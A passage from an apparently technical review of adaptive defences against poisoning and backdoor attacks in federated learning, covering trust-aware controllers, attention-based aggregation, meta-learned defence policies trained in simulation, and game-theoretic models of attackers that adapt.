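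Both attacks are fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the bandit's history could predict which rule it would choose, or manipulate the three observations so that it chose a rule that helped the attack. *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) mixes several rules to counter a related problem, attackers who tailor their updates to a known rule. Choosing a rule at random makes it harder for the attacker to prepare, but the server will sometimes choose one that is poorly suited to the round.

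### Trust as a hidden quantity

The server never observes whether a client is honest, and the methods above deal with this indirectly through weights and counts. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) models it explicitly with a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the controller does not see the full state and acts on a belief, a probability that it revises as evidence arrives.

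Evidence that a client is malicious can accumulate over several rounds even if no single round is conclusive. Suppose the server assigns a client a 20% probability of being malicious and then observes behaviour that is three times as likely from an attacker as from an honest client. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 43%. It rises to 69% if the same thing happens again and to 87% after a third time.

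Palit's controller observes three signals for each client: how well the direction of its update matches the shared model, how far the update's length is from the median, and how the update changes accuracy on a validation set. These signals and the resulting beliefs form its state. Its actions are to increase, reduce or hold clients' trust scores, which then act as weights. The scores follow the formula

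$$TS^{t+1} = TS^t \times (1 - 0.3A + 0.2C)$$

where $A$ measures how abnormal the client's behaviour is and $C$ how useful its contribution. A client with $A = 1$ and $C = 0$ loses 30% of its score each round and has 17% left after five.

The algorithm is a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action, much as a critic does in TD3. The controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward is validation accuracy plus a term for correctly punishing attackers, minus penalties for punishing honest clients and for the success of the backdoor. Calculating the reward requires knowing the attackers' identities and the trigger, so the controller can learn from it only in simulation.

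Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of which took part in each round, and a backdoor attack by 20% of the participants. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 61.5% and backdoor accuracy was 41.4%. Accuracy ended at about 16% with each of three alternatives: a controller that acts at random, a linear controller, and one trained by a different reinforcement learning method. Since even random adjustments lower accuracy this much, the comparison mainly shows that careless changes to the trust scores ruin training. Palit writes that the method outperforms static robust aggregation rules, but reports no test against any of them or against plain averaging.

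The controller's beliefs did not improve over time either. In a separate experiment without comparisons, average backdoor accuracy rose from 1% in the first round to 19% in round 20 and 43% in round 50. Over the same period, the controller's probability of rating a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest client fell from 0.73 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The attack follows a fixed script, but the experiment reassigns the malicious role each round. This may explain the decline, since evidence from earlier rounds may concern a client that has since become honest.

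The method is meant for servers that use *secure aggregation*, a form of encryption that reveals only the sum of the updates. But all three signals require the individual updates. Palit simulates the restriction by removing signals. Without the validation signal, backdoor accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.4%, and with the direction alone it was 47.0%. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Secure aggregation would also hide even the direction.

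### Learning weights from known answers

In a simulation, the malicious clients are known, so the server can compute the best result for each round, the mean of the honest updates. It can then train a network to produce this result by supervised learning, without rewards or trial and error. *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021) does this with *attention*, a mechanism that compares items and weights them by how well they match.

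The network first compresses the updates, layer by layer, to the directions in which they differ. It then works as follows:

1. It takes the coordinate-wise median as a first estimate of the honest mean.
2. It encodes this estimate and each update as short lists of numbers and calculates the cosine $s_i$ between the two codes. Training pushes $s_i$ towards 1 for honest updates and −1 for malicious ones.
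3. It gives each client a weight proportional to $e^{10 s_i}$ and sets weights below $0.5/n$ to zero, where $n$ is the number of clients.
4. It takes the weighted average as the new estimate and repeats the comparison.

Suppose eight honest updates have $s_i = 0.9$ and two malicious ones have 0.6. Each honest client gets a weight of about 0.123 and each attacker 0.006. The attackers' weight is below the lower limit of 0.05 for ten clients, so they drop out. Without the limit, even a weight of 0.006 could do serious harm if the update had a large enough norm.

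Wan and Chen simulated each attack three times with data on the server, using two runs for training and one for validation. They tested the network on MNIST, CIFAR-10, film reviews and the larger image dataset Tiny-ImageNet, with ten clients and one to four attackers. On CIFAR-10, mean backdoor accuracy was 7.9% with the network, compared with 79.1% for plain averaging and 41.5% for FoolsGold, the best alternative. Ordinary accuracy was 68.6%, less than two percentage points below plain averaging.

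They also tried a standard network without attention. Its backdoor accuracy was 77.5%, hardly better than with no defence, because it had learned the order in which the clients appeared in training and failed when that order changed. AdaAggRL's policy is the same type of network, and its input also lists clients in an arbitrary order. The order should matter less there, because the policy sets only the shared scoring formula, not a weight for each position.

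The attackers in these tests followed scripts, and the network had mostly trained on the same scripts. With unfamiliar triggers, the network still worked against one or two attackers out of ten, but not against three or four. Wan and Chen explain that a feature shared by several unfamiliar updates may look like a natural difference in the clients' data.

Training on more kinds of attack did not solve this. The table shows backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. "Reversed updates" is an attack that multiplies honest updates by −1.

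| Attacks in training | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor only | 6.78 | 5.64 | 6.29 | 13.03 |
| Reversed updates only | 8.70 | 10.12 | 9.44 | 34.23 |
| Both | 7.56 | 8.16 | 13.05 | 38.02 |

The network trained without backdoors did surprisingly well. But with four attackers, the network trained on both attacks did worse than either of the others. With four reversed updates, its accuracy was also lower, at 44.7% compared with 66.6% for the network trained on that attack alone. A controller meant to handle many attacks may involve a similar compromise, whatever algorithm trains it.

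Supervised learning gives the network a target for every update, so it avoids the overestimation and delayed rewards that complicate TD3. But it cannot learn that the honest mean is sometimes the wrong target. For example, if the model already contains a backdoor, the server might do better to give extra weight to the clients whose updates remove it fastest, which a reinforcement learning agent could in principle learn to do. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compare their agent with one that optimises only the current round, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from planning ahead.

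### Individual weights compared with shared settings

Weights can deal with attackers who hide within the honest range, such as the two in the earlier example who always send 0.8. A controller that recognises them by their history, or by how their updates affect the model's performance on the server's data, could give them a weight of zero. It could also keep the two honest clients with unusual data who send 5, whom a trim rate of 0.2 removes. A server with suitable data of its own can weight clients correctly even when most are malicious, whereas a trim rate must stay below one half.

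Choosing among rules is less precise than weighting clients. The controller can single out a client only if one of its rules does, and in any given round it can only produce a result that one of those rules would have given on its own. It can, however, switch between methods with quite different assumptions, such as Krum and the median, which is not possible by adjusting a trim rate.

One advantage of shared settings is that the trimmed mean can discard different clients for different parameters, whereas a weight applies to a client's whole update. Suppose there are ten clients and ten parameters, and client $i$ sends −9 for parameter $i$ and the correct value, 1, for the other nine. A trimmed mean with a trim rate of 0.1 returns 1 for every parameter. With client weights $\alpha_i$, the result for parameter $i$ is $1 - 10\alpha_i$. Since the weights add up to 1, the average over the ten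 parameters is 0 whatever weights the controller chooses.

A clipping norm also limits the damage from a controller's mistakes. If the controller wrongly gives a weight of 0.01 to an attacker who sends −9,000, the average shifts by −90. If the server had first clipped updates to a length of 1, the shift would be at most 0.01.

Weights that depend on a client's history are also unreliable when clients can change identities. An attacker can shed a bad record by registering again under a new name, or spread an attack over many accounts. A trim rate or clipping norm, by contrast, applies equally to new and existing clients. Weights also cannot repair a finished model, so neuron clipping or pruning is still needed to remove a backdoor that gets through during training.

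The two approaches can be combined. A server could clip all updates before weighting them, and AdaAggRL could learn the clipping norm by adding a sixth number to its five-number action.

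## Training the controller in simulation and adapting it to the real system

A controller learns which settings work by trial and error, and on a live server each bad trial damages the model that the next round starts from. Training on a live server is also slow. Li and colleagues note that a server may wait up to ten minutes for its clients to respond, so a run of 500 rounds could take three and a half days. That run would yield 500 experiences, enough for about two of the 256-experience batches from which their controller learns. At that rate, the 200,000 training rounds they budget for MNIST would take almost four years.

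The server also cannot properly score the defence settings it tries, because the reward depends on the clients' private data and on a trigger that only the attacker knows. Li and colleagues therefore train the controller in a simulated federated system first (*pre-training*) and adjust it during the first rounds of the real run (*online adaptation*).

### Building the simulation

Simulated clients need data, but the server has only its root data, a random sample of 100 or 200 of the clients' images. It builds the simulation in four steps:

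1. It makes altered copies of the root images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours. It makes 5,000 copies for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, or 250 for each original photograph.
2. It trains a generative model on the copies. For MNIST this is a conditional GAN (generative adversarial network), in which one network produces images of a requested class and another tries to tell them from the training images. For CIFAR-10 it is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in small steps.
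3. It generates as many images as it needs and divides them among ten simulated clients.
4. It picks an attack, has some of the simulated clients carry it out, and runs federated training while the controller chooses the settings.

The generated images are a poor substitute for real ones. A model trained only on them reached an accuracy of 0.57 on MNIST, compared with 0.90 for ordinary federated training. Li and colleagues argue that pre-training is meant to produce a defence policy, not a usable model. This argument is reasonable if the settings that work best in the simulation also work best in the real system.

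In the paper's appendix, the root data are instead 200 images that the server reconstructs from clients' updates during the first 20 live rounds. The server would then need no sample from the clients, but it could not start pre-training until the real run was under way. Those 20 rounds would have no learned defence, and attackers could influence the images that the whole simulation depends on.

The ten simulated clients stand for 100 real ones. Li and colleagues do not say how many take part in each simulated round, but sampling a tenth of them, as the real system does, would leave a single client. If all ten take part, the number of malicious clients stays fixed throughout a simulated run, whereas it varies from none to three or more in the real system. Every data group would also have a client in every round, while a real sample of ten clients misses about three of the ten groups on average.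 The simulation also cannot represent small shares of attackers, such as the five in 100 clients used in the default backdoor attack, which would be half a simulated client.

Simulated runs are also shorter than real ones, with 200 rounds instead of 500 for MNIST and 500 instead of 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The controller is therefore not trained on the second half of a real run, when honest updates have the smallest norms.

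### The Reptile update

The controller has only a few live rounds in which to adjust to the real attack, which may not resemble the average simulated one. *Meta-learning* therefore looks for a starting policy that does well after a little further training, rather than one that earns the best average reward over all the simulated attacks. Li and colleagues use Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018).

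In each iteration of pre-training, the server samples ten attacks, some of which may be the same. For each attack it copies the current policy, lets the copy defend a simulated run, and adjusts the copy with ten steps of TD3. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the current policy and $\tilde\theta_i$ for those of the $i$-th adjusted copy, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\tilde\theta_i - \theta)$$

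where $n$ is the number of sampled attacks. With $\epsilon = 1$, the value that Li and colleagues used, the new policy is the average of the ten adjusted copies.

A small example shows how this differs from training on the average. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$. Under attack A the defender's loss is $4.5\,\theta^2$, so the best value is 0. Under attack B it is $0.5\,(\theta - 1)^2$, so the best value is 1. The controller adjusts $\theta$ with ten gradient steps, using a step size of 0.1. Each step removes 90% of the distance to the best value under attack A, but only 10% under attack B.

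| Starting policy | $\theta$ | Average cost before adjusting | Average cost after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Reptile | 0.39 | 0.442 | 0.011 |

Reptile's starting point has about twice the loss before adjustment but less than half the loss afterwards. Reptile can reach the best value for attack A quickly even from far away, so it starts closer to the best value for attack B.

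Nichol and colleagues give an example in which each task is to learn a sine wave with random amplitude and phase. The average of all such waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained on the average learns only to output a flat line. A network trained with Reptile also starts from a nearly flat line, but it closely fits a new wave after 32 gradient steps on ten points.

Their general explanation uses an approximation for small steps. If the algorithm takes $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ on each task, the expected Reptile gradient is

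$$k \cdot \text{AvgGrad} - \tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)\,\alpha \cdot \text{AvgGradInner}$$

The first term is the same as in training on the average. The second term moves the parameters towards a point where a step that helps on one batch of data also helps on other batches from the same task, which makes later adjustment fast. It disappears with a single step.

For the controller, this second term may be too small to matter. Li and colleagues used $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, which gives the two terms weights of 10 and 0.045. In the example above, Reptile with steps of 0.001 would settle at 0.103, almost the same value as training on the average. The real effect could be larger, depending on how sharply the reward curves and how TD3 scales its steps. Li and colleagues do not include a comparison with a policy trained on the average attack, which would have settled the question.

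One practical reason to use Reptile is that it needs only the adjusted copies, whereas an earlier algorithm, MAML, needs second derivatives of the reward. MAML needs them because it directly optimises performance after adjustment, by differentiating through the adjustment steps. These derivatives take a lot of computation to estimate from simulated runs, and every further step adds more of them.

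### The cost of pre-training

The MNIST controller trains for 200,000 simulated rounds (100 iterations of ten attacks, with 200 rounds per attack), compared with 500,000 for the CIFAR-10 controller.

These totals could be too high or too low. Li and colleagues elsewhere give the length of a simulated MNIST run as 100 rounds, which would halve the first total. But their pseudocode includes new runs at each of the ten adjustment steps, which would raise the totals to two million and five million.

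Even the lower CIFAR-10 figure means a lot of computation. If all ten simulated clients take part in every round, the server has to compute five million client updates by itself, compared with 10,000 in the real run, where the clients share the work. Each update uses 128 images, so the server processes 640 million images, equivalent to 12,800 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. It would not need to run this simulation if it used a median-based clipping norm.

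The server could pre-train the controller once and use it in several real runs if they shared the same model design. A new design would probably require new pre-training, since the controller takes the model's last layers as input. Pre-training also takes longer when it covers more kinds of attack. According to the 2023 technical report from the same project, a universal defence needs an extensive set of attacks, so the policy often takes a long time to converge.

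### What each stage contributes

Online adaptation covers the first 50 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 on CIFAR-10, a tenth of each run. The server stores the states, settings and estimated rewards from these rounds and uses them to update the policy. Fifty rounds provide only 50 experiences, less than a fifth of one TD3 batch. The listed settings for this stage are ten iterations of 100 rounds each for MNIST and 200 each for CIFAR-10. The totals, 1,000 and 2,000 rounds, are twice as long as the full real runs, so most of these rounds must be simulated, presumably while the server waits for its clients.

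To test whether both stages are necessary, Li and colleagues removed each in turn and measured accuracy under the untargeted attack IPM.

| Set-up | MNIST, 250 rounds | CIFAR-10, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, under IPM | 0.6125 | 0.1280 |
| Adaptation only, under IPM | 0.4134 | 0.3755 |
| Plain averaging, no attack | 0.9016 | 0.7082 |

With both stages, accuracy under the same attack was 0.8951 on MNIST with meta-SG and 0.6862 on CIFAR-10 with meta-RL, much higher than with either stage alone.

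On CIFAR-10, the controller pre-trained for half a million simulated rounds did no better than plain averaging without any defence, which scored 0.137 under IPM in the main comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the simulation and the real system. Pre-training alone worked better on MNIST, possibly because digits are easier to imitate than photographs.

Pre-training may still have worked even if the policy performs badly at first, because Reptile trains a policy to do well after adaptation. But a bad start makes the defence depend heavily on adaptation. If adaptation goes wrong, for instance because the server estimates its rewards badly, the server may end up with a policy worse than a fixed trim rate. Each result also comes from one attack and apparently one run, with fixed random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

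### How much root data the server needs

The next test varied the root data on MNIST, again under IPM, with both stages in place. The two captions in the published table seem to be swapped, but the row labels make the intended reading clear.

| Number of root images | Accuracy | Bias of root data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8951 | 0.1 | 0.8951 |
| 60 | 0.8547 | 0.4 | 0.8612 |
| 20 | 0.6902 | 0.7 | 0.7572 |

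The bias is the share of images that belong to one chosen class, so 0.1 means no bias. Moderate shortages lowered results by three or four points, and severe ones by 14 to 20.

Li and colleagues point to missing classes. Their sample of 20 images contained no examples of two digits, and the sample with a bias of 0.7 lacked one. The generative model cannot produce a digit that is absent from its training sample, so the simulated clients never train on it. Images reconstructed from live updates eventually supply the missing digits, but adaptation is slower. A random sample of 20 images from ten equally common classes misses 1.2 classes on average, whereas a sample of 60 rarely misses any. By the same reasoning, a task with 1,000 classes would need thousands of images.

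Missing classes are easy to detect if the server has a list of all the labels. A server for a keyboard app may have no list of the kinds of text its users write, so it could not check what its sample lacked.

### Estimating rewards during live training

In the simulation, the server can calculate the reward exactly because it created all the data and planted the trigger itself. In live training, it has to estimate both. The 2023 version of the method does this using only generated data and triggers, while the later version adds two sources of information from the real system.

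The first is gradient inversion, which AdaAggRL uses to reconstruct images from clients' updates. Li and colleagues reconstruct 32 images per round and allow up to 10,000 adjustment steps, compared with 30 in AdaAggRL. A separate network then removes noise from the images.

The second is Neural Cleanse, a method for reverse-engineering triggers. It searches for a pattern that makes the current model give a particular label to images of other classes. If a small patch in the corner makes the model label almost every image "truck", the patch is probably a trigger or something close to it. The server adds the recovered pattern to its test images and measures how often the model gives them the attacker's label.

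Both sources have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A malicious update need not come from real data, so inverting it may produce meaningless or mislabelled images. An attacker might design an update whose reconstruction shows aeroplanes labelled as trucks. The estimated reward would then be higher for a model that makes this mistake, and the controller would learn to let the attack through. Neural Cleanse can find a trigger only once the model responds to it, so the controller gets no warning until the backdoor has begun to work, although there may still be time to remove it.

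In the inversion procedure, the server is supposed to reuse an estimate from earlier rounds when it has selected no attacker in the current round. This is hard to make sense of, because the server receives updates in every round and does not know which clients are attackers. The rule would suit an attacker, who receives the model only when selected.

### The conflict with privacy

Gradient inversion is normally a threat to federated learning. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that keeping data on local devices is not enough to ensure privacy, because updates can reveal the training examples used to compute them. *SPEAR++* (2025) studies inversion by an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules of training but tries to recover clients' data from their updates. A server that uses gradient inversion to estimate the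 controller's rewards also tries to recover this data, but does so to tune the defence.

At 32 images per round, the server would reconstruct 1,600 images during adaptation on MNIST and 3,200 on CIFAR-10, 16 times as many as the root data contained. If the data were hospital scans or private messages, many clients would presumably object.

Li and colleagues reply that the server preserves privacy by blurring the reconstructed data with noise and distortion before using them. This reply is weak because the server has to reconstruct an image before it can blur it. Blurring may protect clients if someone later steals the stored images, but it does not protect them from the server, and it offers no guarantee like that of differential privacy. In their conclusion, Li and colleagues list privacy-leakage attacks among the threats that future versions should counter, but they do not mention that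 their own defence relies on such an attack.

The seriousness of the objection depends on how well inversion works in practice. *SPEAR++* makes one inversion attack easier to scale, but states that it is still poorly understood when such attacks are a realistic threat. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise describes a gap between demonstrations under controlled conditions and the risk in real deployments. This uncertainty doesn't help the controller much, because inversion gives the server good reward estimates only by revealing what the clients wanted to hide. If inversion fails on real updates, clients lose little privacy, but the server also learns little about its rewards.

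Secure aggregation would prevent the server from inverting any one client's update. The server could still try to invert the sum of the updates, but with ten clients and 128 images each, the sum mixes the effects of 1,280 images. A more immediate problem for the controller is that a server that sees only the total cannot sort values for the trimmed mean or measure the length of an update. Li and colleagues do not discuss secure aggregation, and their system would need substantial changes to work with it.

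A less intrusive option is to collect better data from users who agree to provide it. Li and colleagues note that companies such as Google and Mozilla have trusted testers who accept weaker privacy protection than ordinary users do. These volunteers could supply root data and help estimate clean accuracy, but they could not reveal an attacker's trigger.

### Unknown triggers and target labels

The CIFAR-10 tests against a learned backdoor attack, described above, show how much the server's missing information matters. Meta-SG removed the backdoor when the server had the trigger, the label and the clients' real data. Li and colleagues treat this result as an upper limit, since no real server would know so much.

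When the label was unknown, protection was unstable. Li and colleagues attribute this to the policy sometimes targeting a wrong label. This is puzzling, because the controller's three settings do not refer to any label. A clipping norm that blocks an attack on one class should usually help against the same trigger aimed at another. The explanation could still be right if the wrong label distorted the estimated rewards and so led to poor settings.

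When the trigger was unknown, backdoor accuracy reached nearly 50%. Training the controller against artificial triggers designed for maximum effect evidently did not protect the model from the real attacker's simple fixed pattern, probably because different triggers affect different neurons. A neuron clip range that works against one trigger may therefore not work against another.

Reconstruction during adaptation, using gradient inversion and reverse-engineered triggers, improved both results. Protection against an unknown label became more stable. For an unknown trigger, Li and colleagues report "nearly a 70% mitigation". If this means a 70% reduction from a backdoor accuracy of 100%, about 30% of triggered images would still receive the attacker's label.

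This figure needs some caution because the 2023 technical report uses the same words for a different experiment. In that experiment, the server did not reconstruct anything, and the controller had trained on four fragments of the attacker's actual trigger. The two experiments may have had similar results, or the later version may have kept the sentence without a new measurement.

### Rough knowledge of the attackers and the data

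A server also has to guess how many clients are malicious and how much clients' data differ. In the 2023 version, the server assumed the worst case, so if between 10% and 40% of clients might be malicious, it simulated 40%. This is safe but can be wasteful. By the bound of Chen, Zhang and Huang, if only one of ten clients is malicious, a rule built for four attackers has a coefficient of at least 0.8, while a rule built for one attacker could get as low as 0.125.

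The later version can train on the whole range. In one test on MNIST, the server was given only a range for the malicious share, 5% to 50%. It pre-trained the controller against LMP at five-point steps across that range, then adapted it to real systems with shares of 20%, 30% and 40%. In a second test, the server was given only a range of 0.1 to 1 for $q$, which measures how much clients' data differ. It pre-trained the controller on ten values in that range, then used it at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The controller reached higher accuracy than Krum and a clipped median in every case.

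These were fairly easy tests of adaptation. The attack was the same in simulation and in the real system, and the true values always lay within the range the controller had trained on. Krum was also at a disadvantage, since with ten clients per round it can tolerate at most three attackers, and when 40% of clients are malicious, a round includes four on average.

In the 40% case, at least half of the sampled clients are malicious in about 36% of rounds. In those rounds, no trim rate can remove all the attackers' values without removing everything else. The controller probably limited the damage by clipping tightly, but Li and colleagues do not report which settings it chose.

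## Game models for attackers that adapt to the defence

In those last tests, the attackers used the scripted LMP attack in both simulation and the real run, whatever the server did. A more capable attacker would study the defence and respond to it. The best defence settings and the best attack then depend on each other, so Li and colleagues model the server and the attacker as players in a game.

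### Attackers that learn

In the project's 2023 workshop paper, Pan and colleagues describe scripted attacks such as IPM and LMP as solving a problem for the current round only. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, as the server does. Its state is the shared model, its action is the set of updates its clients send, and its reward is the total damage to the model over the whole run. Such an attacker may do little harm in early rounds if that lets it do more later.

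In 2022, Li, Sun and Zheng introduced an untargeted attack in which the attacker learns how the server reacts by practising on a simulated federated system. Two of the three later worked on the controllers of Li and colleagues. For backdoor attacks, *POLAR* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker who learns from feedback in each round did up to 40% better than earlier attacks against six defences.

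Li and colleagues use learned attacks to stand in for unknown ones. A controller that withstands the strongest attack should also withstand weaker attacks with the same aim. For untargeted poisoning this is true almost by definition, because the strongest attack is the one that lowers accuracy most. But this reasoning applies only to attacks that the learning attacker could have chosen. Li and colleagues argue that a learned attack can mimic any other because its actions are complete model updates, but in their experiments the attackers choose only three numbers.

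### Two trim rates against two attacks

A small example shows why a controller trained on scripted attacks can fail against an attacker who learns. Suppose an untargeted attacker can use either a "loud" attack, which sends extreme values, or a "quiet" one, which sends harmful values within the range of honest updates. The server can set a trim rate of 0.1 or 0.3. The table gives invented figures for the model's final accuracy.

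| Trim rate | Loud attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The lower rate leaves some extreme values in the average. The higher rate removes them, but it also discards more honest values, so the quiet attackers' values make up a larger share of the rest.

If the attack never changes, the server faces an ordinary decision process. Let $\theta$ stand for the controller's parameters and $\xi$ for the attack. The best controller solves

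$$\max_\theta J_D(\theta, \xi), \qquad J_D(\theta, \xi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^t r_D^t\right]$$

where $r_D^t$ is the defender's reward in round $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $H$ is the number of rounds. In the table, the solution is 0.3 against the loud attack and 0.1 against the quiet one, with an accuracy of 0.70 in both cases.

Now suppose the controller has trained only against the quiet attack and has settled on 0.1. If a learning attacker then switches to the loud attack, accuracy falls to 0.40. The training results don't show this weakness because they cover only the quiet attack, against which the controller did as well as possible. More training against the quiet attack would not help.

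Retraining after each failure may never end. The server responds to the loud attack with a trim rate of 0.3, the attacker goes back to the quiet attack, the server returns to 0.1, and the cycle starts again.

### Committing first

A *Stackelberg game* breaks this cycle by fixing the order of play. The leader commits to a strategy, then the follower observes it and responds. Li and colleagues make the server the leader, a cautious choice because it assumes that the attacker knows the defence.

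If $\phi$ stands for the attacker's parameters and $J_A$ for the attacker's expected total reward, the server's problem is

$$\max_\theta J_D(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*(\theta) \in \arg\max_\phi J_A(\theta, \phi)$$

Under the second part, the attacker chooses the best response to whatever the server has chosen. In the table, the best response to 0.1 is the loud attack, which leaves an accuracy of 0.40. The best response to 0.3 is the quiet attack, which leaves 0.50. The server should therefore commit to 0.3.

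It can do better by committing to a random choice. Suppose the server draws its trim rate secretly before training starts and picks 0.1 with probability $x$. The attacker knows $x$ but not the result of the draw. Expected accuracy is

$$0.70 - 0.30x \ \text{ under the loud attack}, \qquad 0.50 + 0.20x \ \text{ under the quiet attack}$$

The attacker picks the attack that gives the lower expected accuracy. The server does best at $x = 0.4$, where both attacks give an expected accuracy of 0.58. Keeping the draw secret therefore raises expected accuracy by eight points, even though the attacker knows the odds.

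A controller trained with TD3 cannot randomise its actions, because its finished policy is deterministic, so it could get at most 0.50 in this game. The game model of Li and colleagues allows random policies, but they give up this advantage by training with TD3.

*Static* games like this one, in which each side makes one decision, also appear in research on wireless networks. In *Securing NextG Systems against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (2023), the server sets the probability of admitting each of two clients, and the attacker decides whether to attack one, both or neither. A *Markov game* extends this to many rounds, with the shared model as the state. Both players then have to consider how their choices affect the model used to start the next round.

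### When the server does not know the attacker

A real server doesn't know what kind of attacker it faces. Li and colleagues describe each malicious client by its objective (untargeted or backdoor), its method (such as IPM or DBA) and its configuration, which includes the trigger, the target label and what the attacker knows. The attack *type* $\xi$ combines these descriptions for all malicious clients. The server has a list of possible types and a probability distribution $Q$ over them.

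This makes the game *Bayesian*. In a *Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium*, the server chooses the policy with the best average result across types, given that each type makes its own best response:

$$\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\left[J_D(\theta, \phi^*_\xi, \xi)\right] \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\phi J_A(\theta, \phi, \xi)$$

For a type that follows a script, the response is simply the script.

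Suppose three types of attacker are equally likely. One always uses the loud attack, one always uses the quiet attack, and one learns. The next table shows the accuracy that remains under each type. Its last row describes a server that adapts, which the next subsection explains.

| Defence | Loud script | Quiet script | Learning attacker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
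| Always 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Adapt to the observed attack | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the server must choose one trim rate and keep it, the equilibrium is 0.3.

The answer depends on $Q$, which must be estimated. Li and colleagues suggest listing all reported attack methods and weighting each by how often it occurred. This is reasonable for scripted attackers, who do not react to the defence, but less reliable for attackers who choose their method after seeing the defence, since a new defence may make a once rare attack the most attractive.

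### Committing to a way of adapting

The Bayesian equilibrium does not use evidence that arrives during training. If the server receives extreme values in every round, it can infer that it is facing the loud script, but it has already committed to one policy for the whole run.

Li and colleagues therefore propose the *meta-Stackelberg equilibrium*. The server commits to a starting policy and to a method for changing it, and the attacker responds to both. In the version that Li and colleagues analyse, the method is a single learning step:

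$$\max_\theta \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[J_D\big(\theta + \eta \hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),\ \phi^*_\xi,\ \xi\big)\right]$$

$$\text{where} \quad \phi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\phi \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[J_A\big(\theta + \eta \hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau),\ \phi,\ \xi\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of the models, defence settings and malicious updates in a run against the attacker. The term $\hat\nabla_\theta J_D(\tau)$ estimates from this record how to change the policy to raise its reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The server does not need to identify the attacker's type, because the record already reflects it.

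If all the attackers follow fixed scripts, the game model reduces to ordinary meta-learning. The game matters when an attacker anticipates how the defence will adapt. Pan and colleagues point out that meta-learning alone is not enough, because an attacker that learns can come to evade the adapted defence.

The last row of the table shows both effects. A server that adapts scores 0.70 against either script, if the accuracy lost in the first few rounds is negligible. But a learning attacker can behave quietly until the server settles on 0.1, then switch to the loud attack. Accuracy then drops to 0.40, lower than if the server had kept 0.3 throughout. Adapting still gives the best average accuracy here. If more than half of all attackers were learners and the two scripts remained equally common, committing to 0.3 would be better.

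In principle the server could choose its method of adaptation with this danger in mind, because the definition in the workshop paper includes the method as a second thing to optimise. In practice, Pan and colleagues fix the method as one or more gradient steps and optimise only the starting policy.

Li and colleagues' controller stops learning when online adaptation ends, a tenth of the way through the real run. After that, its settings still change as the model changes, but the policy that produces them is fixed. An attacker who knew this could wait for the adaptation to end. Li and colleagues do not report testing the controller against an attacker trained to do this.

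### The nested learning algorithm

Pre-training for this game has to find a good starting policy for the server while working out how each attacker would respond. The algorithm, *meta-Stackelberg learning*, does this with a loop inside a loop. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The server samples several attack types from its list.
2. For each type, it makes a copy of the current controller and adapts the copy to that attacker in a simulated run.
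3. It freezes the adapted copy and lets the attacker learn against it. This is the inner loop.
4. It simulates runs between the improved attacker and the adapted copy, and estimates how the controller should change to do better.
5. It averages these estimates over all the sampled types and moves the starting policy accordingly. This completes one pass of the outer loop.

The meta-RL controller trains on scripted attacks and skips the third step. For meta-SG, Li and colleagues gave the attacker ten learning steps in each inner loop.

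The first table shows why the attacker learns for several steps before the server moves. Suppose the server starts with $x = 0.1$, so it nearly always uses a trim rate of 0.3. The attacker learns in the inner loop that the quiet attack is best, and the server responds by raising $x$, which improves its result against that attack. Once $x$ exceeds 0.4, the attacker switches to the loud attack, and the server then gains by lowering $x$. With small steps, the server ends up close to the solution of 0.4. If the server moved before the attacker could find its best response, it would be training against an outdated attack, and the two could cycle as described earlier.

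The inner loop does not produce every attacker that the definition allows. The server adapts its copy in the second step, before the attacker starts to learn, and the copy stays frozen throughout the third step. The attacker therefore learns to beat a defence that has finished adapting, but never learns to mislead the adaptation. In the second table, it could discover the loud attack once the server had settled on 0.1, but it would have no reason to behave quietly beforehand to make the server settle there.

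The simulated attackers may also lack variety. Li and colleagues start them from attacks already trained to beat existing defences. Their main text lists five such defences and an appendix table lists four, but the appendix text mentions only two for untargeted poisoning (Krum, and clipping followed by the median). If there were only two starting attacks, each would appear about five times in the ten samples drawn per iteration. Repetition gives the attackers more practice, but attackers that start from similar attacks may end up with similar tactics.

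A simulated backdoor attacker also needs a target label, which a real server may not know. Li and colleagues have the simulated attacker aim for the label that gives the triggered images the lowest loss, which is the easiest one to reach. This is a sensible worst case, although a real attacker may want a particular label for other reasons.

### What the convergence theorem promises

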